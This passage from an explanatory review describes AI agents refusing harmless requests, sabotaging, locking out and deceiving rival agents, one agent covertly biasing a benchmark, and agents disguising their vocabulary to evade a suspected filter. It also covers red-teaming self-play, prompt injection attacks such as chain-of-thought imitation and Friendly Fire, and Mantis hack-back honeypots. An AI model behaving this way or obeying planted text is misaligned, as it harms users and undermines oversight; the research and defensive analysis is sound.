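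This happened even though the defender lost reward for refusing harmless requests. One likely reason is that the attacker learns to make harmful and harmless requests look alike, so the defender can infer less from the wording and is safer refusing anything doubtful. Private reasoning brought the figure back up to 85.2%, and adding ordinary conversation examples raised it to 93.6%, close to the result for fixed data with the same examples. On a Llama model whose safety training had been removed, the figure was still lower with self-play (80.6%) than with fixed data (89.4%).

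Because the attacker and defender shared one set of weights, Llama sometimes began refusing to write attacks when playing the attacker. This happened in fewer than 10% of the model's saved versions.

Pan and colleagues saw a milder form of excessive caution. In one version of their training, the defenders' replies became 13.3% shorter over the last 50 steps, which the researchers call "defensive overcompensation". The main version compared each agent's reward with the average for its side, which made learning more stable.

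Continually updated rules can also become more restrictive without further attacks. Le and colleagues built a library of 14 policies from 11 harmful episodes, then gave the agent harmless tasks. Its refusal rate rose from 0% to 5.1%, and its score on the tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When the system kept writing policies during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some legitimate tasks involved steps that looked harmful out of context, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The system's judge wrongly marked these as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar tasks.

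#### Repeating what works

Attackers also take shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of attacks. The variety of attacks was equivalent to using 1.9 equally common tactics against the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

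A later experiment suggests that updating the defender during training may only delay the attacker's loss of variety. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one attacker against a defender that also learned and another against a frozen defender. Tava measured how much attacks on the same target differed from one another before and after 12 rounds of attacker training. The attacker facing the frozen defender retained 49.6% of its original variety, and the one facing the learning defender retained 89.1%. Tava ran each condition only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

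The cause seems to lie mainly in the reward. Tava used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that *CHASE* and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also use. The attacker writes 16 attacks on the same target, and each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then weights each attack by

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is its score. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful wording more likely and the rest less likely, with no reward for being different. The successful attacks are already more alike than the full set, so the next 16 tend to be more alike too. Attacks closest to earlier successes went on to succeed 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those closest to earlier failures, which keeps the process going. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every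 weight is zero, which is a form of disengagement.

Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they faced a single defender. Using many defenders, each resistant to different things, partly remedied this because an attacker does better by finding the particular weakness of the one it faces. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. *DACE* takes a more direct approach by rewarding the attacker for varied strategies.

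#### Exploiting the judge

The attacker can also win by exploiting the way a program or model scores the contest. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted Chinese characters as a violation, so the defender lost the round for giving a reasonable answer. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases. They automatically rejected some other easy wins, such as those where the attacker asked a model to translate harmful text already in the request.

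Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker increasingly changed the intent of the requests it was supposed to disguise, so its success rate was a poor measure of its skill. To check whether their defenders had only learned to score well with a particular judge, the researchers trained one with a different judge and tested it with the original. That defender still improved, so overfitting to the judge is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

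### Strategies new to the experimenters

Liu and colleagues say that their attackers discovered "genuinely novel" strategies. One piece of evidence is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. The original model's perplexity was 8.62 on its own attacks and 24.74 on the trained attacker's. But a model generally predicts its own writing well, so any change in style would raise the figure, even if the strategy was not new.

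Their other evidence comes from GPT-4o, which sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker using a published list of 35 jailbreak tactics. The results show that the self-play attacker used a wider range of tactics, but this method can't reveal new ones because GPT-4o had to assign every attack to a tactic already on the list.

Pan and colleagues measured how far their attackers' prompts had moved from the jailbreaks they started with. The distance fluctuated early in training and then grew. This too is weak evidence of new strategies. It doesn't even show that the prompts became more varied, since they could all have moved in the same direction. Pan and colleagues also claim that only joint training produces "collaborative defense behaviors", but their evidence is a better safety score, and they don't describe what the agents did differently.

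The best-documented case is an attack in which GPT-Red imitates the defender's private reasoning, or chain of thought. GPT-Red places text in a search result that looks like the defender's own notes, including an invented policy and a decision to run a command. The defender mistakes the notes for its own earlier reasoning and runs the command. GPT-Red began with crude orders to ignore previous instructions and developed this type of attack only later in training. It worked on a wide range of models. GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6, after training on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted them 95.9% of the time.

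Wallace and colleagues call the attack "independently novel" at the time of discovery, and note that Ye and colleagues found it at about the same time. The attack was therefore new to the experimenters, but it exploited a weakness that existing models already had. Whether it meets the other half of the definition of novel behaviour is less clear, because an attacker might have found it without a defender that was also learning. Wallace and colleagues trained some attackers without such a defender. These attackers specialised more and tended to repeat themselves, but Wallace and colleagues do not report whether any of them found the same attack.

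GPT-Red's other successes used more familiar ideas. It posed as a trusted administrator to get an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50, and it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Huang and colleagues chose the ten flaws in their web experiment in advance, so we can't tell from a rising number of exploits whether the methods were new.

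These studies therefore document one clear type of attack that was new to its experimenters, and another group found it independently. They document no comparable new defensive strategy. None of these studies reports that the researchers listed the strategies they expected before the experiment, so even the clear case depends on the experimenters' judgement afterwards that they had not seen the attack before.

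## When each side reads text the other side wrote

GPT-Red's imitation of private reasoning worked because a defender has to read text that an attacker may have written. An LLM-based security tool is in the same position whenever it reads logs, code or messages. An attacking agent also reads web pages, error messages and banners (the text a server sends to anything that connects), all of which the defender controls on its own network. Neither side's model reliably separates the material it is examining from the instructions it is supposed to follow.

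Each side can therefore change what the other is trying to do, as well as how likely it is to succeed. The two-asset game doesn't allow for this. A defender that watches asset A three quarters of the time loses at most 0.75 per round on average, whichever asset the attacker strikes, but this guarantee assumes that the attacker can't influence where the defender looks. Suppose the attacker strikes A every time and also plants a message that makes the defender watch B in one round out of ten. The attacker gains 3 in those rounds and an average of 0.75 in the others, which raises its overall average to 0.975.

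### From planted text to changed action

When an AI agent reviews proposed changes to a public software project, someone outside the project can submit a change whose description includes a sentence meant for the agent. The submission starts the agent automatically. The software around the model copies the description into the prompt along with the owner's instructions, and the model receives both as one run of text. It may treat the planted sentence as part of the job. The software then carries out the action the model has written, using the permissions the owner gave the agent, and adds the result to the prompt, so the model's later steps build on it. Microsoft (2026) found this basic pattern in review tools from several vendors.

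An attacking agent goes through the same steps when it reads a server's reply, except that the defender writes the text and the agent acts with the attacker's permissions.

David C of the NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special permissions by someone who lacks them. He contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in this way.

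### Mantis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used this weakness against attackers. Their system, Mantis, adds decoys to a real server, such as a file service that lets anyone log in or a login page with an obvious flaw. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis puts an instruction in the reply, formatted so a person wouldn't see it on the screen. Waiting for the break-in gives Mantis some evidence that the visitor is hostile. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made progress, especially if the instruction looked like the next step of the attack.

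Mantis has two modes. The passive mode leads the agent into a tarpit, an endless tree of fake folders with tempting names. Each level can list thousands of folders, which fills the model's input and raises the attacker's bill. The active mode, called a counterstrike, gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

The researchers tested Mantis against three open-source attacking agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated each set-up ten times. The agents attacked three practice machines with very easy flaws. This is the hardest kind of test for Mantis, because an agent that finds the real flaw quickly may never touch the decoy. The agents succeeded in about 90% of runs without Mantis and fewer than 3% with it. Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95% of the runs it defended. When Mantis failed, it was usually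 because the agent couldn't break into the decoy, moved on to another service and never read the planted text.

No agent that entered the tarpit of endless folders turned back, though each trial ended after at most 30 rounds. An agent tested alone would not wander like this, but the wandering doesn't count as novel behaviour because Mantis was designed to cause it.

The attackers in these tests knew nothing about Mantis, so the results have the same weakness as a static evaluation of a guardrail. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could tell their agent to avoid known decoys or could filter out known phrases. They argue that attackers would still need people to supervise their agents, which would make large automated campaigns more expensive.

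### Recognising an AI attacker

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to observe attacks. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) built one to count AI attackers. It offered remote login at ten internet addresses in various countries, and its replies contained instructions that a visitor could follow only by understanding language. Ordinary attack scripts can't follow such instructions, and people who follow them take several seconds to read and type, whereas the researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

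In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. The other seven amount to roughly one possible AI agent per million attempts, but the method detects only agents that obey the planted text. An agent that ignored it would look like an ordinary script, since most scripts also respond within 1.7 seconds. The count is nearly two years old and covers only one kind of publicly accessible service.

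Later honeypots respond to what the agent does. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during an attack, based on the agent's earlier actions, and AgentTrap sends fake replies that build on one another.

Developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, and people who build attacking agents teach them to spot decoys such as honeypots. One such agent, Rouxii, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, compared with 19% without them. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) proposes that an agent with a limited budget screen machines before connecting, rank those that remain, and disconnect if a machine looks fake from the inside. A defender might respond by making its real servers look like honeypots, though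 this is an inference from the policy, not a tested defence.

*Say Shibboleth* describes a honeypot that works without prompt injection. A fake service offers something an attacker wants, such as login credentials, but first requires a written record of the change the visitor is making. Writing the record serves the agent's own goal, so training it to reject planted instructions doesn't stop it from complying. The defender then compares the writing with samples from known models.

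The researchers measure how well a request separates two agents by the total variation distance between their answers. This is 0 if both agents give each answer equally often and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose one model mentions a backup plan in 80% of its records and another does so in 30%. That detail alone gives a distance of 0.5. A defender who considered the two models equally likely could use it to guess which one wrote a record and be right 75% of the time.

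The system identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. If the agent gave a believable model name when the service asked, the system used that name. Otherwise, it relied on the agent's writing. In a separate test with four candidates, it identified the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, in 92% of runs. Agents told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing. A defender could use this information to decide what to do next, and the Mantis paper had already suggested tailoring planted text to the attacker's model.

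### Friendly Fire

AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) describes an attack in the opposite direction, called Friendly Fire, which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated in July. They added misleading text and files to an open-source library, then asked coding agents to check it for security problems. The agents took the planted text as a description of routine security work and ran the attacker's program on the user's machine without asking.

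The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products had a mode that lets the agent approve its own commands, using a classifier to allow those that seem safe and stop those that seem risky. According to The Hacker News (2026), users were exposed if they had switched on this mode and then used the agent on code they didn't control. The researchers wrote the planted text for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other models. In some runs, newer models detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The demonstration ended once the program had run, and there were no reports of criminals using the method.

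The AI Now Institute argues in its policy brief that changing the models can't fix the problem, and advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also rejects human approval of each command as a remedy, because busy people stop reading the requests. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees about the cause but disagrees with the conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames letting one process read untrusted text, run commands and reach sensitive systems. The agents in the demonstration could do all three, so the result doesn't show that separating those abilities would fail.

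Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*.

A month later, Anthropic made the self-approving mode, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans, so more users met the first condition for the attack. Anthropic had also been strengthening the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent. However, the attacks came from a search against an older model, Claude Opus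 4.7, so they were not adapted to the models or classifiers in the test. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The difference between this result and the 720 failures resembles the gap between static and adaptive tests of guardrails.

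Anthropic's data support the AI Now Institute's doubts about human approval. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The institute treats people's poor record as a reason not to use these agents, but Anthropic treats it as a reason to automate approvals.

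### Planted text in real attacks

In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent running on a Claude model, attacked several public software projects. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, describes how the account filed two bug reports there, with instructions for a Claude-based agent that assigns incoming reports to teams. The instructions referred to some of the defences in that agent's prompt and told it to disregard them, so this was an adaptive attack.

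Datadog's agent recognised the manipulation both times and carried on with its normal task, but two refusals are little evidence of safety. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6.

About two hours before failing against the language model, the same attacker got into another Datadog project through an ordinary flaw in an automated script. It succeeded on its second attempt, 18 minutes after the first. The attacker added a harmless change on a separate branch, but Datadog's rules for all its GitHub projects prevented it from altering the main code.

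The campaign also tried to use developers' own assistants against them. Pillar Security reports that after breaking into a project run by Aqua Security, the attacker published a malicious extension for a code editor. The extension started any AI coding agents on the developer's machine with as few restrictions as possible and told them to collect credentials.

At least one agent has followed planted instructions in a real attack. Tenki, which sells a code-review tool, describes an incident at the coding-assistant project Cline, also in February. Text in the title of a bug report misled a Claude-based agent that sorted the reports, which let the attackers steal a credential for publishing new versions of the software. They released an unauthorised version, available for less than eight hours, that installed a harmless AI agent. Cline's agent was not a security tool, but one that read the same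 titles with the same permissions would also have been exposed to the attack.

### When both sides plant text

Researchers have observed deceived agents acting with their owners' privileges, in the laboratory with Friendly Fire and in a real attack with Cline. This suggests that the same could happen to a tool with wider powers, such as one that can lock accounts or change firewall rules. An attacker might then be able to open a firewall without breaking into it, by planting a line in a log that the tool reads.

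Attackers can exploit a countermeasure. Researchers have observed this in the simulated contest between robot programs, where later attacks targeted code that the defence had added. A safeguard can also hinder the defender. Willison notes that in a few of Rehberger's tests, auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code.

The danger that defences like Mantis pose to their own users is inferred from their design. The instructions they plant for an attacker would appear in records of the attack, and the defender's own log-reading agent might follow them. An attacker who found the instructions could also copy them into a message that the defender's agent was likely to read. After a successful counterstrike, the defender would be examining files on the attacker's machine, where the attacker could have planted its own instructions.

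Planted text can also reach harmless readers. According to The Hacker News, a library's maintainer once planted an instruction to delete all the code, and Claude Code stopped it. The agent of anyone using the library could have read that instruction. A company's authorised penetration tester might also break into a Mantis decoy, and Mantis could not distinguish the tester from a criminal's agent.

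The remaining danger, also an inference, is that a deceived attacker strikes a third party. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a defender could waste an attacker's bandwidth by having the attacker's agent scan fictitious machines. If one of the addresses turned out to be real, the defender would have directed the agent at an outsider. Attacking agents have hit outsiders without any such deception. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations. The test environments should have been sealed off from the internet. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) adds that Anthropic found no sign that the models were trying to cheat on their tests.

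A counterstrike puts third parties at more direct risk, because attackers often work through hijacked computers, and the machine that the defender takes over may belong to an earlier victim. Laws against unauthorised access, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, contain no general exception for retaliation. The designers of Mantis acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and kept their experiments to isolated machines. Two of them, Pasquini and Ateniese, also co-wrote *Say Shibboleth*, which classes the active mode as a form of hacking back and therefore not generally applicable.

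Striking back is also least effective against careful attackers, who can run their agents in a sandbox with nothing worth seizing. And because Mantis acts within seconds of a break-in, nobody has time to find out who owns the attacking machine.

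## How automated reactions escalate

A defence that strikes back within seconds, as Mantis does, may face an attacking agent that reacts just as quickly. The two can then enter an escalation loop, in which each side's reaction provokes a stronger one from the other.

### A model of escalation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, studied this problem in arms races between countries. In equations he published in 1939, a country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has to pay for. If x and y are the two countries' arms, then

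dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

where g and h stand for old grievances. The race runs away when kl is greater than αβ, which means that the countries' reactions to each other outweigh the restraint that comes from cost.

A simpler version works in rounds. The attacker acts with some intensity, measured for example in actions per minute. The defender responds with b times that intensity, and the attacker then responds with a times the defender's. Each round multiplies the attacker's intensity by ab, which is called the loop gain. The conflict grows if ab is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

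Suppose an attacker reacts with a = 1.2 times the intensity of the defender's last response, and the defender reacts with b = 0.9 times the intensity of the last attack. An attack of intensity 100 draws a response of 90, which draws an attack of 108. The loop gain, a × b, is 1.08, so the intensity doubles in about nine rounds. Two teams of people who each take a day to react would take 18 days to double it, which is long enough for someone to notice, while two programs that each take a quarter of a second would take less than five seconds.

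The defender's reaction in this example is always weaker than the attack it faces, so a test on recorded attacks would miss the escalation. But the defender can stop the growth on its own by keeping b below 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

Intensity can still climb to a high level when the loop gain is just below 1. Suppose the attacker adds 10 units of new activity every round, whatever the defender does. The intensity levels off at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 with a loop gain of 0.5, but at 10/(1 − 0.96) = 250 with a gain of 0.96.

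More participants also make escalation easier. If three agents each react to the combined actions of the other two with a multiplier of 0.6, their total activity grows by 20% at every step, whereas with only two agents it would shrink by 40% per step.

The model's multipliers never change, whereas real systems learn, run out of money or reach a limit. For example, a tool can't lock an account that is already locked. The model also measures all actions on one scale, although guessing a password and shutting down a server are hard to compare. Neither side in the model can disable the other, or work out why the other is reacting and stop. The model is therefore better at showing when a small disturbance will grow than at predicting how a conflict will end.

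### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents could do all of these things. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a server running a Python program and told each copy to convert the program to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Only one conversion could end up running on the server, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model they tested.

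Nobody told the agents to attack or defend anything, but with every model, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own software as something harmless or as another agent's. Each agent was therefore both an attacker and a defender. Their measures grew more aggressive as the conflict went on, and eventually included malicious software that copied itself.

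The researchers sorted the conflicts into four groups by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way. The rest were still unresolved after the four hours.

In the model, an agent that uses force removes its opponents' ability to react, and a passive agent sets its own multiplier to zero. A truce changes every agent's multiplier at once, but it requires them to realise that the others are following conflicting instructions and are not hostile.

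The models differed greatly in how often they reached a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in written notes, and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

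The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then undid what it had done and agreed to a truce, and the researchers counted these as truces. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict. A more capable model can use force sooner, and on a real network those lockouts could do harm before the agent reversed them. The agents sometimes recognised this risk. A Mythos Preview agent that was considering a lockout noted that it might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable.

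A truce can also fail the people the agents work for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test the program's speed in each language and keep the winning version. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the conversions their users had asked for, although none of the three users had agreed to the contest.

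Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. Training may also contribute to escalation. Anderson reports that Claude models began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to training on business tasks and partly to training that made the models harder for hostile agents to exploit. The behaviour disappeared when the company left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. Training an agent to resist manipulation may therefore make it more aggressive, although it is unclear which kind of training was responsible.

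Similar truces are unlikely in a real intrusion. The three agents had no reason to fight once they understood the mistake, and each could reasonably expect a human to resolve it. An intruder's agent and a company's defender system have opposing goals, and the defender should not accept a settlement that lets the intruder keep part of the network. The early stages of the conflict are more relevant to real intrusions because the agents invented countermeasures against an active opponent without being told to.

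### How often automated systems fight

The blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the researchers created the conflict by choosing instructions that could not all be carried out, and made fighting possible by giving every agent full administrative control of the server. The post argues that these conditions seldom occur together in normal use, so the experiment can show how a conflict unfolds but not how often one starts. It adds that the researchers tested only Claude models and released no code or formal paper.

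The 98% figure is not a forecast for deployed agents, and the sabotage in the experiment does not show that most agents on shared servers will fight. But a similar conflict has also arisen by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months before the experiment, reports that a faulty set-up placed Mythos 5 agents in the same workspace while they were supposed to be solving mathematics problems. They shared files and a limit on how often they could use a service, so they got in one another's way. Many of them shut down the others' programs, and some protected their own by disguising them or launching decoys.

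Some of these agents also wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping their programs when it found certain words, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. An agent that reacts to the wrong cause can keep a conflict going after the original problem has gone.

This was the only such incident that Anthropic found in its monitoring of internal use. Such conflicts are therefore very rare as a share of everything the models did, but most of that work gave agents no reason to conflict. The monitoring doesn't show how often agents come into conflict when they share resources or have incompatible instructions, which would be more useful to know.

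The objection is also weaker for security tools than for coding agents. A tool that contains intrusions needs the power to lock accounts and stop programs, and its job is to deal with opponents. Two defender systems from different vendors could also conflict by accident. One might restart a server to install a patch while the other keeps isolating it because of the unexpected restarts.

#### The Wikipedia bots

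Wikipedia offers a much longer record of automated systems working in the same place. Its volunteers run bots, programs that make routine edits. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied how often these bots undid each other's edits between 2001 and 2010, and concluded that bots designed to help the encyclopedia often got into "sterile 'fights'" that could last for years. The media widely covered the claim as an example of harmless programs getting out of control.

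In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker repeated the study and disagreed with its conclusion. They examined 561,936 cases in which one bot had undone another's edit to an article, across seven language versions. In 93.9% of these cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reversed the change in return. Most reversals came months or years after the original edit.

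The difference comes from what counts as a fight. Suppose an editor renames an article, and a bot updates the links that lead to it. Months later another editor restores the old name, and a second bot changes the links back. The second bot's edit counts as a reversal of the first's, but both bots follow the same rule for links and may even run the same code. Geiger and Halfaker found that this kind of tidying and similar work on links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reversals. The most striking example is from March 2013, after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, when a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. It was removing links that a new central database had made unnecessary, and the community had approved the job beforehand.

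Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the reversals were real conflicts, and at most 4%. For the lower figure, they counted only cases in which two bots undid each other's edits on the same page and the reversals came within 180 days. They then excluded cases that the bots' edit descriptions identified as routine work. Because those descriptions can be wrong, they also checked samples of the edits. Both researchers had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it. This experience helped them interpret the edits, but it also gave them a reason to think well of the system. They published their data and code so that others could check their work.

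Some of the real conflicts resemble the one in Anthropic's experiment. In 2009 an administrator told one bot to move articles into a renamed category but forgot to update the page that gave another bot its instructions. The second bot moved the articles back, and the first moved them again. In July 2016 a faulty bot called CyberBot II kept deleting references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. They reversed each other 41 times on one page in four days, and 396 times in all. CyberBot II's edit descriptions still labelled these deletions as rescuing sources. Its developer switched it off and fixed the fault after editors complained.

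Each reversal by these bots triggered one more of the same kind, a loop gain of 1, so the conflict continued without escalating. Another pair of bots kept undoing each other's changes to the format of links from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed, but they did little damage because one of them ran only every month or two. The Claude agents had more ways to react, so when one method failed they could try a stronger one.

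Wikipedia's rules for bots also help explain the low rate of conflict. A committee has to approve each bot's task in advance, every bot has a known operator, and any administrator can block one that misbehaves. An organisation can impose similar rules on its own tools, but not on an attacker's.

The dispute also shows that security logs can be misread. If one tool blocks an internet address and another unblocks it a week later, the tools may be in conflict, or the second may be removing an expired block. Counting reversals can't distinguish these cases. Quick, repeated reversals on the same account or file are a better sign of conflict, but someone still has to find out what each tool was meant to do.

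### Why similar agents make the same mistake

Three copies of one model may have escalated together partly because they reasoned alike. In other experiments, Anthropic found that agents built on the same model make very similar choices, even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, the researchers asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and more than half chose either a program that draws realistic light or one that translates its own source code. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

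This matters because organisations often rely on some systems working when others fail. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same defender system, and each copy has a 1% chance of misjudging a certain kind of event. On average, 10 copies will get each event wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the number will usually be close to 10 and almost never more than 25. If all the copies make the same choice, all 1,000 fail together 1% of the time and none fail otherwise.

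Partial similarity is enough to cause large swings. If N copies each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance in the number of failures is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 copies and p at 1%, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3 when ρ is zero and about 32 when ρ is only 0.1. Customers could not judge this risk if a vendor reported only the average error rate. An attacker who found an event that triggered the mistake could also use that event against every customer.

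Similar reactions can also feed an escalation loop. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Asking more often makes sense for one agent in a queue, but when every agent does it, the queue gets worse and each agent has more reason to ask. Similarly, if 50 copies of a defender system react to the same event, the attacker faces 50 reactions, and the loop gain depends on their total.

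Anderson describes two ways one error could reach many agents. Agents can pass a bad idea to one another, or they can all encounter the same thing in a shared environment, such as a widely used website or a company's main code repository. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread from agent to agent is currently easy to limit. Blocking messages between agents wouldn't help with errors from a shared environment, because those can reach many agents without any communication between them. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to make the same mistake.

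Similar agents can also coordinate instead of fighting. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. This tendency to coordinate may have helped the Mythos 5 agents reach truces, since each was dealing with a copy of itself. The experiment with the truces never put different models on the same server, so the truce rate could be lower when agents are less alike. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different instructions and histories and will not all be Claude models.

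### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in a few minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. This event, the Flash Crash, is the best-known case of automated systems apparently driving one another to an extreme. The systems were trading programs, and none had been designed to harm the others.

US financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, set out an explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second,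 bought some of the contracts and began trading them rapidly with each other. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

The loop-gain model gives a rough idea of how selling could keep growing. If each contract sold leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, the program responds by selling 0.09k more, which is more than one contract if k is above about 11. The order's size limited the growth, since the program had to stop at 75,000 contracts.

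At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-mini futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Five seconds is a long time for these programs, and the pause gave buyers time to return. Because this happened only once, nobody can be certain that prices would have kept falling without the pause. It covered only the E-mini market, and many individual shares kept falling afterwards, with some trading for a cent.

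The argument over causes went on for years. CME Group, which runs the exchange, replied that the investor had legitimately been trying to protect itself against losses, and had sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising again. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the record of orders and found it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They thought the regulators' explanation fitted the data better.

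Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. If so, testing their programs on an ordinary day would have shown much the same behaviour as on the day of the crash. The crash day differed in what the rest of the market was doing.

The exchange's safeguard worked without identifying a culprit, which helps when a loop runs faster than anyone can investigate it. A company could build similar pauses into its security tools, but while the exchange could make every trader in its market wait, the company could not make an attacker stop.

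## Machine attackers against machine defenders, from 2016 to the Hugging Face intrusion

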